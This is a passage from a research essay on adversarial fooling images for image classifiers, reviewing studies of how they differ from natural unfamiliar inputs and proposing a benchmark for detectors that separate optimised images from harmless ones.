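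Testing groups of inputs can reveal differences too faint to see in a single image. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that adversarial examples as a group differ statistically from ordinary data, but the test becomes less reliable with fewer examples and cannot identify which inputs are adversarial. Nine fooling examples scattered among 18,900 rejected inputs would hardly affect the statistics. They might stand out if they all came from one account, but a batch of harmless pictures from a new type of camera might stand out too.

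### Harmless images from the same tools

A network can learn to recognise the tool that produced an image without learning whether anyone meant to mislead a classifier. Nguyen and colleagues found this with an AlexNet they had retrained with an extra class for fooling images. They tested it on 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred on the PicBreeder website, using the same kind of pattern-producing network (CPPN) that had generated the fooling images. It put 45 of them (64%) in the fooling class.

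Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the network had learned features common to CPPN images, which helps explain why it was harder to fool with new CPPN patterns. If used to detect attacks, however, the same network would have wrongly flagged most of the PicBreeder pictures.

An image's purpose can also change after it is made. Nguyen and colleagues entered some of their evolved images in a competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them. A visitor who photographed one and uploaded it to an image classifier would not be attacking the classifier, even though the image was optimised to fool a network.

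### Images between noise and photographs

*AdvFoolGen* (Ding, Thakur and Li, 2021) generates images that are deliberately hard to categorize. Its generator takes a photograph and a faint layer of noise, and produces a distorted picture that keeps some of the photograph's colours and shapes. The pictures have more structure than static, but they are not convincing as photographs. Training rewards the generator for producing images that stay close to the original photograph, that a second network scores as realistic, and that push the classifier towards its two least likely classes.

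Researchers tried three ways of retraining a CIFAR-10 classifier to recognise distorted images made by a generator. One kept the label of the original photograph, one added a new class for each of the ten original classes, and one put all the distorted images into a single extra class. The classifier labelled only about 25% of the distorted images correctly with either of the first two methods, but about 95% with the single extra class. It could therefore learn that an image came from the generator much more easily than it could learn what the image originally showed.

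Retraining did not protect the classifier well against new attacks, which still succeeded 27.3% to 58.1% of the time. Ding and colleagues attribute this to differences between the images from generators saved at different points in training. They counted an attack as successful whenever the classifier failed to choose the extra class, even if it gave the original photograph's label. In some of these cases, the classifier may therefore have labeled a distorted image correctly.

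Hu and Pang's images are hard to categorize because they look natural. The attack uses StyleGAN, an image generator, trained on photographs of faces or on cartoon faces. It starts with a random code and adjusts it until a classifier gives the generated picture a chosen label, such as "airplane". A person would usually recognise a face, so the picture is not a fooling example in the sense used here, but it is also not a natural unfamiliar input because the attack optimised it against the classifier.

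The attack succeeded on all 100 attempts in every setting when it had full access to CIFAR-10 classifiers, and 83% to 97% of the time when it had access only to their outputs. Hu and Pang then added detectors, set to accept 95% of ordinary images, and required each picture to both pass the detector and get the chosen label. The table shows the results for one CIFAR-10 classifier design, with full access. OE trains a classifier on a large collection of unfamiliar images. ATOM selects difficult ones and also trains on altered versions of them.

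| Detector | Unfamiliar images accepted without an attack | Attacks with faces that succeeded | Attacks with cartoon faces that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 55.0% | 96% | 87% |
| OE | 0.11% | 44% | 13% |
| ATOM | 0.014% | 86% | 56% |

ATOM accepted the fewest unfamiliar images when there was no attack, but the attack fooled it more often than it fooled OE. So when ATOM accepts a face, the best explanation might be that someone searched for a face that would fool it. This depends on how common such attacks are, and on whether ATOM accepts ordinary generated faces as rarely as it accepts other unfamiliar images.

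### Origin or detectable traces

On one view, a fooling example differs from a natural unfamiliar input only in how and why it was made. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish adversarial changes from other changes in an image's appearance by their malicious intent. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that adversarial examples and mistakes on randomly corrupted images manifest the same phenomenon. If so, an attacker's search may find errors of a kind that also occur by chance.

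A simple attack shows that the image alone cannot always reveal its origin. Suppose an attacker has a large collection of natural unfamiliar photographs and submits random ones to a private copy of the system until one passes. The attacker then sends that photograph to the real system. Its distribution is

$$p(x \mid \text{sent by attacker}) = p(x \mid N, \text{accepted})$$

Suppose an attacker draws unfamiliar photographs at random from a source and keeps only those that pass. They have the same distribution as natural unfamiliar photographs from that source that pass by accident, so no test that examines only the image can tell the two apart better than chance. ImageNet-O was built in much the same way, although its images were also selected by hand.

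The attacker has to try many images if the system rarely accepts unfamiliar ones. At ATOM's acceptance rate of 0.014%, an attacker would need about 7,000 images on average to find one that passed. Finding one with a particular label would take about 70,000 if the accepted images were spread evenly over ten classes. If only one in a billion passed, the attacker would probably have to alter or generate images instead, which might leave traces that make the attack easier to recognise.

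There is good evidence that some attacks leave traces. Images produced by SPOOK, an attack on CLIP and other image encoders, stop working after cropping or compression, and decisions about adversarial examples are often unstable. But the traces may not be specific to attacks. *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) describes a detector trained on house numbers and adversarial examples, without any natural unfamiliar images. It still detected photographs from three other collections, with scores of 97.26 to 99.87 out of 100. The detector is useful for rejecting unfamiliar images, but an alarm from it would not show that anyone had attacked the system.

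The traces may also be absent. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit features useful for classifying real data from those that do not. It predicts that the first kind will be about as stable as natural test images under random changes such as those used in training. Similarly, AdvFoolGen images still fooled a classifier retrained on JPEG-compressed images 24% to 51% of the time.

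Human reviewers may not be able to tell the difference either. *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024) tested an attack that hides one picture inside another, where the hidden picture appears when software shrinks the image. Most participants realised the images were causing the problem, but only 9% noticed the noise and only two people said directly that someone had tampered with the images. Even after learning of the attack, participants often mistook attacked images for harmless ones and vice versa. People should find static easier to spot, but spotting it does not tell them whether it came from an attacker or a broken camera.

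The first view is therefore correct in principle, because two identical images can have different origins. Traces can still help detect particular attacks. The rarer a trace is in harmless images, the more suspicion it should raise. Finding no trace does little to rule out an attacker who knows what the detector looks for.

### A benchmark that would decide

Standard tests do not measure whether a detector can tell fooling examples from natural unfamiliar inputs. *GIT* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which mixes images from an unfamiliar data set with correctly classified ordinary images. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* adds attacks on both kinds of image, but the detector still only has to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Karunanayake and colleagues point out that even this task lacks a standard set of attacks, and that attackers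 can change unfamiliar inputs far more than most tests allow.

A suitable benchmark would give a detector only unfamiliar inputs and ask which ones someone had optimised against a classifier. It would need:

1. Natural images that receive high confidence, such as those in ImageNet-O, along with corrupted files and pictures from faulty cameras.
2. Fooling images from several attacks, including static, evolved patterns and SPOOF, with some types of attack kept out of training.
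3. Harmless images from the same tools, such as PicBreeder pictures and blank images with random pixel changes.
4. Comparisons between natural and optimised images with similar confidence and density, so that these two quantities cannot give the answer away.
5. Adaptive attacks on the detector that makes the distinction.

Images from AdvFoolGen and from Hu and Pang could form a separate category, since they are optimised but do not always meet the definition of a fooling example. The labels should come from records of how each image was made, because reviewers can only judge what it looks like.

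The benchmark should report AUROC and the fraction of alarms that would be correct at a realistic base rate. In the earlier example, for half of the alarms to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about 0.04% of the other rejected inputs. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is this low would require testing about 7,000 harmless images with no false alarms.

One version of the benchmark should provide only the images, and another should add the history of queries from each source. If detectors did no better than chance on new attacks with the images alone, but succeeded with the query history, operators would know to invest in record-keeping. If detectors could still tell optimised images from harmless ones made with the same tools, even after an adaptive attack, that would be strong evidence that optimisation leaves traces that are hard to remove.
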